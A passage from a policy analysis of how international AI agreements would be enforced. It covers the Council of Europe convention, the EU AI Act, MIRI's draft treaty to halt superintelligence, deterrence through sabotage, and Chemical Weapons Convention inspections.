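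Two articles explicitly continue to apply to research. Article 13 calls on parties to enable supervised environments for testing AI, "as appropriate". Article 25 requires them to exchange information about significant effects of AI, including risks arising in research and the private sector. This is the convention's closest equivalent to a duty to report incidents, but it too applies only "as appropriate", so each government decides what to share. A state that did not report a serious laboratory accident could claim that disclosure was not appropriate, and the other parties might never learn about the accident.

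Article 16 comes closest to a power to pause AI. It requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party also decides whether a ban is needed, so a government that considered the question and banned nothing would have complied. The same article requires parties to have measures for managing risk, which should include testing before first use "where appropriate", but it gives no outside institute the power to stop a release if the tests go badly.

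### Three declarations

Of the 21 signatories, only Norway, Ukraine and the EU had submitted declarations by late October 2026. The others may wait until they ratify.

| | Norway | Ukraine | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 5 September 2024, on signing | 15 May 2025, on signing | 15 May 2026, on ratifying |
| Choice for private actors | Apply Chapters II to VI | Take "other appropriate measures" | Apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act |
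| Law named | None | None | The AI Act, with other EU law in support |
| Territory | No limit declared | Excludes areas under Russian occupation | The territories where the EU treaties apply |

A Norwegian company would face only the duties that Norwegian law gave it, even though Norway's declaration has no qualifications and so sounds the strictest. This is because Chapters II to VI mostly instruct governments to "adopt or maintain" measures. Ukraine has left itself flexibility and could end up stricter or more lenient than Norway. The EU has made the same formal choice as Norway but named a statute with its own regulators and fines. Domestic law is therefore a better first guide than the declaration to what a company risks in each place.

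The EU's declaration also omits development from the activities it covers. According to the log of changes in Overheid.nl, it covers private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. The AI Act still applies to some of a developer's work if the developer wants to sell in Europe.

Parties may amend their declarations at any time. The drafters expect those that begin with other measures to develop their approach as they regulate the private sector further, but a party could also apply the convention's duties to companies first and later switch to a voluntary code, without a vote by the other parties or a waiting period. A party can also withdraw from the convention without giving reasons, and withdrawal takes effect after three to four months. But a government that merely found the duties on companies inconvenient would have little reason to leave,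 because amending its declaration would attract less attention and let it keep its seat.

### A ban on reservations with one exception

On paper, Article 34 of the convention permits only one reservation, for federal states. The reservation lets such a state accept the duties in a way that respects the constitutional division of powers between its central government and its states or provinces. The central government remains fully bound. If a matter belongs to states or provinces that the constitution doesn't require to legislate, the central government must send them the relevant provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act.

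The United States, Canada and Switzerland could all use this clause if they ratified. In the United States, it would probably matter more for the algorithms that state police forces and benefit offices use than for frontier developers, because Congress could regulate developers, whose business crosses state lines. No signatory had made the reservation by late October.

The ban on other reservations does little to constrain a reluctant state. Article 3 already excludes military AI, so a state needs no reservation to keep it out. If a state wants to spare its companies binding rules, it can make a declaration instead. Because the treaty offers that choice, the declaration isn't a reservation, and other parties have no right to reject it, though they can discuss its effects when they meet. The convention therefore has a uniform text that most governments can sign, but its members may end up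 with very different duties, particularly regarding the companies that build frontier AI.

### Who could complain, and to whom

The convention contains several procedures for following up on its duties. Nearly all the ones that could lead to a penalty are domestic.

| Provision | Who could invoke it | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Remedies and safeguards (Articles 14 and 15) | A person whose rights an AI system affects; a campaign group, where national law lets it complain | Redress from a national authority or court |
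| National oversight (Article 26) | The oversight body itself, or someone who complains to it | Orders or fines, if national law provides them |
| Periodic reports (Article 24) | Other parties, in the Conference | Questions and recommendations |
| Conference of the Parties (Article 23) | The Council of Europe's Secretary General or Committee of Ministers, or a majority of parties | Discussion and non-binding recommendations |
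| Dispute settlement (Article 29) | A party in dispute with another | Negotiation, or a procedure that both sides accept |

The convention's remedies are its most useful part for individuals. Someone refused a benefit after an AI system assessed her claim should be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to a competent authority. But the convention requires these remedies only as far as a party's other international obligations do, and only in a way consistent with that party's legal system. The duty to document AI systems applies to those that could "significantly affect" human rights, and the drafters let each party decide which systems those are. She also could not easily rely on the convention itself in an EU court, which applies a treaty directly only if its terms are clear and unconditional. A person worried about a training run would have even less recourse,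 because no AI system has yet made a decision about him that he could contest.

National oversight bodies must be independent and impartial, with the powers and expertise to do their work, but the drafters accept oversight from inside a government department if it is separate enough from the officials it supervises. The bodies oversee the convention's duties only "as given effect by the Parties", so in a country that relied on a voluntary code for companies, even an independent, well-funded body could have nothing to enforce against an AI developer.

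Each government must report on its implementation within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that. The convention does not provide for on-site checks of these self-reports. The Conference decides their format under rules that it must adopt by consensus, so a single party could resist a demanding questionnaire. According to the Council of Europe, the Conference determines how far parties have implemented the convention, and its findings and recommendations help to ensure compliance. In practice, government representatives would be judging one another, and many would know that their own government's report was due for review.

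A government that suspected another of a violation could not call a meeting of the Conference alone, because it would need a majority of parties. The Conference can restrict a party's participation only after the Council of Europe has expelled that party for serious violations of human rights or the rule of law or, if the party is not a member, has cut relations with it on similar grounds. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia has not signed the AI convention. A party that ignored its AI duties but committed no such violations would keep its right to participate.

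Dispute settlement depends on the consent of the accused state. The parties must seek a peaceful settlement, but the drafters note that the states concerned have to agree on any procedure. An accused government could therefore negotiate for years and refuse arbitration. Few governments would start a dispute in the first place. If Uruguay failed to protect people in Montevideo from a biased algorithm, Norway would gain almost nothing by disputing it, so in the earlier condition for enforcers, B is close to zero and even a small C is too much. Norway couldn't sensibly retaliate by suspending its own duties either, since the people who lost protection would be Norwegians.

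Europeans have a stronger international enforcer under an older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals against any of the 46 members of the Council of Europe, and its judgments bind them. Someone whose government used AI to spy on him unlawfully could take the case there, but the Court cannot rule on breaches of the AI convention itself. It also has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan.

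### What the EU's choice adds

The EU's declaration matters because the AI Act gives the European Commission powers that the convention doesn't give to anyone. The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Among existing laws, these rules are the closest to the compute threshold in the conditional AI safety treaty.

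These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Its AI Office can require a company to hand over documents and information, and can evaluate a model itself if these are insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigation. It can demand that the provider reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider. Members of the public have no comparable formal way to complain to the Office about a model's training, although the Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about infringements.

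A provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The same maximum applies to ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access for an evaluation. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A rich developer might pay €600 million for a decisive advantage, but exclusion from the European market would harm it for longer and also affect the businesses that had built products on the model.

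Enforcement is also easier for the Commission than it would be for a foreign ministry. The Commission acts under a statute, has dedicated staff and doesn't need another state's consent. It would still have to consider American retaliation before it fined or excluded a leading American company. By December 2026 it had held these powers for only about four months, too short a time to show how firmly it would use them in a serious dispute. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

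The Act shares several of the convention's gaps. It doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also suggests an exemption for models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission would therefore have little power over a developer that trained a powerful system elsewhere, used it for its own research and stayed out of the European market.

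The convention contributes little to this enforcement. The AI Act entered into force a month before the convention opened for signature, and the EU would have the Act without any treaty. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), which reproduces the Commission's case for ratification, starts with the Act. The proposed decision in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) approves the Union's declarations together with the convention. By the definitions used here, the EU's record would be compliance without enforcement, because the convention requires what the EU had already decided to do. Ratification might make it slightly more embarrassing for the EU to weaken the Act later, but it wouldn't prevent this as long as the remaining law still served the convention's purpose.

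### Hollow, or unfinished

Critics object mainly to the exclusions and to the vague duties on companies. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that unclear duties endanger legal certainty, especially because private companies do so much to develop and deploy AI. The article also calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption", which is somewhat too strong because security activities must still respect human rights law and the exclusion doesn't cover other uses of the same system. But each government decides for itself which activities concern its security, and the convention has no procedure for overruling that decision.

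Civil society groups had raised the issue while governments were still drafting the treaty. *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper by CINGO, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, began with the European Convention on Human Rights as the centrepiece of the Council's system. The comparison is awkward for the newer treaty because the older one allows governments to restrict certain rights for national security but requires them to justify each restriction, if necessary before a court. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* is more resigned to the exemptions and regards them as the usual way to satisfy many nations at once.

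Downs and colleagues would probably see the convention as a shallow treaty. The drafters did not intend it to create new human rights or human rights obligations, and a party may meet many of its duties by keeping its existing laws. Its obligations are heavier for countries with weak protection against automated decisions, where the articles on information and complaints could require real reforms.

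The convention's defenders consider its flexibility an advantage. The Macedonian news site Meta.mk reported that when North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to fit the measures to each country's institutions and called it crucial for effective implementation. His government planned to compare its laws with the convention before ratifying, so the treaty may already have prompted some extra work. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the convention as a global baseline and the AI Act and related EU laws as a higher standard.

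The defenders' better argument is that a framework convention is supposed to be incomplete. States first agree on principles and a forum, then add stricter rules once they trust each other or understand the problem better. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the drafters expected major changes to take the form of protocols, which are additional treaties that parties may join separately. A protocol on frontier models could set a compute threshold and provide for inspections. Ordinary amendments would be less useful because they take effect only after every party has accepted them.

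The Council of Europe has built up treaties in this way before. Its data protection convention opened for signature in 1981, entered into force in 1985, and attracted 55 ratifications, nine of them from outside the organisation. A 2001 protocol added a duty to have independent supervisory authorities, and governments agreed on a general modernisation in 2018. The precedent supports the defenders' claim that a loose text can grow stricter and attract distant members, but adding the supervisors took twenty years. Such a delay would be harmful but tolerable in dealing with discrimination by welfare software, and far too long for frontier training. A protocol would also bind only the states that chose to join it.

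In November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling for a different kind of international agreement, one on technologies with global security implications and modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Members passed it by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, and want the EU to take a leading role in the agreement.

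## The draft agreement to halt superintelligence: who would act on each article

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest draft of a treaty on frontier AI, with a long commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft's fifteen articles cover much of what the Council of Europe's convention leaves out, including a training limit, chip controls, international inspections and the use of force. A forerunner, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development when few people had put such ideas into treaty language.

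Scher and colleagues offer their text as an illustration and concede that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it. They expect smaller steps first. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a path that begins with joint declarations, followed by secure channels between American and Chinese officials. These channels resemble the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up.

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It says that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The two versions share most of their wording but differ sharply on who makes the decisions.

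### Fifteen seats or two

The book version creates an international agency with a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and the other parties elect the remaining ten members for two-year terms. No member has a veto, so eight votes can send inspectors into any member state, including the United States and China.

The paper replaces this council with one that initially has only two members, the United States and China. They act by consensus, and each can veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who run the agreement day to day. They may invite other governments to join their discussions or, eventually, the council. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and that a small council can change the rules faster.

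The paper contains some articles that a veto makes stricter and others that a veto makes weaker. If an activity is forbidden until both governments approve it, either can enforce the ban by refusing. But if both must agree before anyone acts against a violator, either can block action against itself.

### What the draft forbids

The draft agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require supervision of runs above 10²² FLOP. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, though people could still use those models. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal under the agreement. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before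 it exists.

Owners must also declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the paper's assumptions, 16 H100s would take a week to reach the supervised level and two years to reach the banned one, so cheating with an undeclared cluster below the limit would be slow.

The table gives the procedures in the paper's version.

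| Articles | Who may invoke them | Who decides | Deadline | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (IV) | The technical body; a party that discovers a forbidden run must report it | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a supervised run | Before training starts | Developers |
| Chips (V–VII) | The technical body | The technical body, subject to either council member's veto | Registration within 120 days; 14 days' notice of transfers | Chip owners and manufacturers |
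| Research (VIII–IX) | The technical body and national agencies | The technical body classifies research, subject to veto; national agencies punish | None for penalties | Researchers and their employers |
| Whistleblowers (X) | Anyone with credible information | No vote to make a report; consensus to act on retaliation | None | The whistleblower and any state that offers asylum |
| Challenge inspections (X) | Any party | The council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours of the council's call | The host, which may expose secrets; council members, who fund the coalition |
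| Disputes (XI) | Any party | The council, by consensus | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | A party that the council finds in violation |
| Protective actions (XII) | Any party | The acting state; the council reviews afterwards | None | The acting state, its target and civilians nearby |
| Withdrawal (XV) | The departing party | That party alone | 12 months' notice | The departing party, which gives up its chip clusters |

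### Training and chips

A developer planning a supervised run must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both countries then visit the site, and the run needs their written approval. Either country's inspectors can refuse, and the article does not limit the grounds for refusal or provide an appeal.

This is the easiest rule in the draft to enforce, since an inspector only has to withhold a signature. But a Chinese inspector could hold up a harmless run in Virginia, and an American inspector could do the same in Shanghai. Each government would have some reason not to obstruct harmless runs, because the other could retaliate the next day. The technical body may exempt safe uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars, but either government can veto the exemption.

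The technical body can order a pause in a supervised run if the model shows worrying abilities. The general veto appears to cover these orders too. If so, the United States and China could each cancel a pause imposed on one of their own companies. The conditional AI safety treaty has the same weakness.

The chip articles depend heavily on domestic authorities. Within 120 days, each party must find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips, which it updates every 90 days. Officials could use sales records, electricity data and mandatory reports from owners to find the clusters. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be hard to hide and think intelligence services can probably find those of around 10,000, but finding clusters below about 100 chips is quite difficult. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to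 move them into a monitored building and use them remotely.

New chips are easier to control. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Under the draft, parties would presume against selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, which is outcasting in Hathaway and Shapiro's sense. Members would get the chips in exchange for accepting supervision. But the most useful enforcers would be TSMC and ASML, and neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands would have a seat on the draft's council. Taiwan probably couldn't join as an ordinary party either, so the drafters suggest that it accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

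### Researchers and informants

Limits on computation would become less effective if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

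The draft agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or help developers evade supervision. The book version goes further and restricts all research into types of AI other than machine learning. Each party must set up or empower an agency to punish violations at home. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development, so it may be possible to keep track of most of the key people.

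Proving a violation would be harder. A few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method and describe it as an improvement to medical software. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses the MIRI draft as its model, takes no position on which research should be forbidden. It notes that the choice of inspectors affects political support and security, and that countries won't trust each other to police themselves. American courts might strike down some penalties as violations of free speech. American law already treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone produces it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Constitution allows this.

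Whistleblowers could help fill the gap, and they can report without a vote. Article X protects employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, as well as relatives at risk because of a disclosure. Parties must not dismiss or prosecute them, and must offer them asylum. Contracts that forbid such reports are void. Retaliation violates the agreement, but the council would need China's consent to find that China had retaliated. In practice, whistleblowers would depend on the country that gave them asylum for protection.

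The article could also deter informants, because the technical body must conceal their identities but also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese project might fear that his own government could work out who had written the report. He could go straight to American officials instead, since the protections also cover people who inform another party, but Chinese prosecutors might call this espionage. The drafters considered rewards for informants and noted that some would see these as payment for citizens to betray their countries.

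### A nine-day training run

Suppose a party secretly trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the legal limit, on 10,000 H100s. At full speed, each chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format the draft uses as its standard. If the developer achieves 40 percent of that, the cluster performs about 3.96 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and

3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3.96 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 758,000 seconds, or 8.8 days.

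The next table follows the book version and assumes that a rival notices the run as soon as it starts and asks for an explanation before requesting an inspection. It allows one day for the council's vote. The book version requires the council to vote on certain changes if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, but does not clearly apply this deadline to inspections.

| Time since the start | Event | Share of the run completed |
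|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days | Acknowledgement due | 17% |
| 2.9 days | Run passes the legal limit | 33% |
| 5 days | Explanation due | 57% |
| 6 days | Council approves an inspection | 68% |
| 7 days | Host must admit inspectors | 80% |
| 8.8 days | Run ends | 100% |

The inspectors arrive less than two days before the training run ends, or after it ends if the rival takes two days to notice it. Admitting them doesn't stop the training, because the council still has to find a violation and choose a response. By then the developer may have copied the finished model to another site. The draft lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the building, but not data sent over the network.

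A party could save time by going directly to Article X, which doesn't require it to wait for an explanation. With a one-day vote and 24 hours for access, inspectors could enter on the second day, before the run had passed the limit. A government confident in its satellite images would probably do this. One with only a rumour might ask for an explanation first, to avoid using up one of the twenty challenge inspections that each country must accept a year.

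The deadlines in the paper are the same, at 36 hours, five days and 24 hours. But the paper sets no time limit for the council's decision and requires consensus, so China could block the inspection of a run in China, and the United States could block one on its own soil. Inspectors must also be acceptable to both the accuser and the accused, although the technical body keeps lists of approved people to reduce delays. Scher and colleagues reduce the problem by having both powers gather their own intelligence, which needs no council approval. This might establish that a violation was under way, but the council could still fail to act.

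The run could finish even sooner. In their own estimates, Scher and colleagues assume that chips use a less precise number format, which doubles their speed, and run at 50 percent of their maximum speed. At that rate the run would take three and a half days and finish before the explanation was due. With 100,000 chips at the original speed, it would take 21 hours, though a cluster that large would be very difficult to hide.

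The nine-day case exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the drafters don't think a model of this size would be a superintelligence. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same cluster would take almost ten months, more than enough time for every deadline in either version. In a declared facility, cameras and inspectors should also detect a forbidden run long before a foreign government complained. A cheater would have to use hidden chips or shut the inspectors out, and shutting them out would itself be a warning. But hidden chips are plausible. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and a secret cluster of 10,000 would use 1 to 10 percent of them.

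### Permission to use force

Article XII allows a party to act without waiting for the council. A party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to start, may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The target may be another party, a state outside the agreement or a private group.

The acting state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, unless time is short. It must act proportionately, publicly explain its reasons and targets, avoid civilian harm where practical and stop once the threat is gone. It may not annex territory or try to overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to treat a justified action as aggression or to respond to it with reprisals or sanctions.

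Under Article II, unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. The nine-day run would therefore meet the main condition for an attack, even though the drafters consider models of that size safe. The attacker would still have to show that a strike was necessary and proportionate, which would be difficult for a run so far below the dangerous level.

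The council reviews the action only afterwards. In the paper's version, it could not condemn an American strike without American agreement. The book's version at least leaves the decision to a majority of fifteen, who must report to all the parties.

Scher and colleagues consider force essential to the agreement's power to deter. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk three months before the paper, Scher (2025) mentioned destroying infrastructure as a possible response to violations. Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals who face a common threat.

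The promise not to retaliate is an attempt to make enforcement less risky. But the state most likely to retaliate is the one whose data centre has just been hit. If that state is a party, its attacker already believes it has broken the agreement. Under the draft, it would have to keep its promise when it had the strongest reason to break it. A state outside the agreement would not have made the promise.

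### The case from self-defence

The drafters appeal to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. They argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, and that the danger could develop too quickly for a state to wait for harm to begin. Self-defence would then have to include stopping the project in advance. They also think states would use force against such a threat whatever a treaty allowed, so clear conditions might at least prevent some abuse.

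Precedents for attacking dangerous programmes include Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built and that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that governments sometimes carry out such attacks, but not that the attacks are lawful.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Many lawyers think a state may also use force just before it is attacked. The traditional test, which goes back to a British raid on the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837, requires a danger so immediate that it leaves no other choice and no time to deliberate. A training run fits this test badly, because its developers may not intend to attack anyone and nobody can be sure that the model would be dangerous. *Weapons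 of Legal Justification* (Naderi, 2026), an article about the strikes of June 2025, argues that Israel's claim of pre-emptive self-defence was a pretext. It appeared in an Iranian law journal, which is hardly a neutral setting, but many Western lawyers also reject force against a threat that is still developing.

Some lawyers would answer that a danger is imminent when a state has reached its last chance to prevent it. This is the drafters' best argument, since there might be no later chance to stop a superintelligence. But the argument still requires that the danger lead to an armed attack. It would also help any government that wanted to bomb a rival's laboratory and could find an expert to call the research dangerous.

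The treaty could not remove the objection, because the Charter prevails over other agreements where they conflict. Parties might argue that they consented to strikes on their own territory by joining, but this would not cover states that never joined. Lawyers also disagree about whether consent given in advance is valid, especially if the government objects at the time of the strike.

Cyber sabotage is easier to justify than an air strike. According to Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the vast majority of cyber operations probably fall below the legal threshold for force, so a state wouldn't need to claim self-defence. Other rules against interference between states would still apply. An air strike could never qualify as a countermeasure, but a limited cyber operation might if the target state had broken the agreement.

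Even a lawful strike could do a great deal of harm to civilians. Scher and colleagues seem optimistic in suggesting that violators' data centres could be shut down without much collateral damage. Some banks in the United Arab Emirates reported outages after attacks on Amazon data centres there in early 2026, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Just Security's analysis of the legality of Iran's attacks describes damage to an Amazon site in Bahrain, which reports attributed to a drone hitting nearby. The draft would reduce the danger somewhat by keeping AI chips apart from other computers, but hospitals and businesses might still depend on the models running in a targeted data centre.

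### Deterrence without a treaty

States could also threaten sabotage without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no major power tries to build superintelligence because each knows its rivals could disable the project. They compare this to nuclear deterrence. They deny advocating attacks on AI facilities, but argue that such a standoff may soon exist anyway and that governments should learn to keep it stable.

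The idea has an advantage over the MIRI draft because it needs neither ratification nor a council. A cyberattack may also have few downsides for the attacker, which makes the threat easier to believe than a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country.

Deterrence depends, however, on rivals being able to see and reach each other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes this a condition of stability and describes responses that escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. A state that could see little might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain,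 which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter creates a further legal problem because it forbids threats of force as well as force itself.

A treaty could provide some of the visibility that deterrence lacks. The MIRI draft's register would show each government where its rival's chips were, and Scher and colleagues mention that concentrated chips are easier to disable. But a general would see the same register as a list of targets. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem with monitoring.

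### The price of leaving

Article XV lets any party withdraw, with 12 months' notice, if it judges that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. START, the 1991 US-Soviet nuclear arms treaty, used very similar language but required only six months' notice, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The paper describes START as perhaps the closest precedent for such an agreement.

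The draft also requires a departing state to surrender or destroy its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during the year of notice. Its authors could not readily find this condition in earlier treaties. After leaving, the state remains open to attack under Article XII.

A small country that buys all its chips abroad might obey a requirement to dismantle its AI industry in order to leave the agreement. The United States or China probably would not if it had already decided that the agreement was against its interests. It could announce its withdrawal, keep its chips and challenge the other power to respond. The commentary acknowledges this difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Parties could deter withdrawal by placing important equipment in third countries, which could confiscate it,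 but they would have to agree to this while they still trusted one another enough.

### Strict for the other side

The United States would have a strong interest in enforcing the rule on chipmaking equipment against China. Sales between parties need the council's consensus, so the United States could block China's purchases indefinitely with the treaty's authority. China would prefer to rely on the neighbouring rule, which sets a presumption that parties may sell each other finished AI chips. That presumption is nearly the opposite of current American export policy. The United States could still veto individual approvals, which would give China good reason to question the benefit of having joined.

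The United States and China would each want the training limit to bind the other. The United States would give up more at the start, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of its technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If American officials believed their lead was larger or more valuable than that, they would be tempted to treat the limit as a temporary measure that applied only to other countries.

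Inspections would divide each government, because its intelligence services would like to enter the other side's military data centres but keep foreigners out of their own. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, and both powers would probably claim that many of their sites were sensitive. They would be similarly inconsistent about whistleblowers. The United States, for example, would welcome an engineer who exposed a secret cluster in China but might prosecute one who told Beijing about a cluster in Nevada.

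The United States and China would find it much easier to agree on enforcement against other countries. If a smaller country built an undeclared data centre, both powers would benefit from stopping it and would lose little by denying it chips. The smaller country could not vote on the inspection or veto the penalty. The two powers could also amend the paper's agreement by themselves, and the changes would bind even parties that objected. Under the book version, an amendment needs every party's acceptance. A smaller member that disliked the new rules could complain at a review conference every three years, or leave and lose its chips.

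## The Chemical Weapons Convention: routine inspections used, challenge inspections unused

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague runs it, with a staff of inspectors and an elected Executive Council of 41 members. Any party can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, and only a very large majority of the Council can stop it. No government has used that right in almost thirty years, while OPCW inspectors have carried out thousands of routine inspections. By contrast, the paper version of the MIRI draft would let inspectors enter a suspected data centre only if the United States and China both agreed.

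### Visits to declared sites

Each party must declare any chemical weapons it has, along with the plants that make or handle certain dangerous chemicals. OPCW inspectors then check that the declaration is accurate. The American Chemical Society calls these routine inspections "cooperative events". Between April 1997 and June 2014, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries. It reached over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that governments had declared. It completed its 3,000th inspection of the chemical industry in August 2015 (Diplomat Magazine, 2015). Inspectors have since visited roughly 200 industrial sites in a normal year, so the total number of inspections is now probably well above 7,000. India had received 383 inspections by June 2024, according to its National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

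Routine inspections happen partly because no government has to accuse another. OPCW staff choose the site, and the host expects a visit eventually. Host governments also do much of the enforcing through their own laws. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* explains that British law requires companies, universities and individuals that work with certain toxic chemicals to admit the inspectors. A plant manager who turned them away would have to answer to British officials.

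By 2023, the OPCW had also supervised the destruction of every declared stockpile, 72,304 tonnes, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*. But inspectors on routine visits cannot find what a government leaves out of its declaration. Syria declared 26 sites in 2013, and the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

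### The right to demand an inspection

Challenge inspections exist for such cases, and their main rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. The accusing government sends the Council and the OPCW's Director-General a request naming the site and the suspected breach. The Director-General must inform the accused government at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. That government may not refuse the inspection, but it can dispute the boundary of the site. An annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the deadlines.

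| Hours after the inspectors enter the country | What the host must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 | Started to record vehicles leaving the site |
| 24 | Accepted the requested boundary or proposed a wider one |
| 36 | Brought the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 | Let them inside |

The host of an undeclared site can have five days, including the 12 hours' warning, before inspectors enter. Inspectors can enter a declared chemical plant much sooner, after at most 24 hours for the journey and three hours for a briefing.

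Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, negotiating with the host over what they may see. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to checking whether particular chemicals are present. It may also have the inspectors pick a share of the buildings at random instead of opening them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. The inspectors report both what they found and how far the host cooperated.

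The Council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If neither sits on the Council, any eleven members can prevent it from stopping the inspection by abstaining or staying away. If an inspection instead needed a majority's approval, 21 members would have to vote for it, and every abstention would help the accused.

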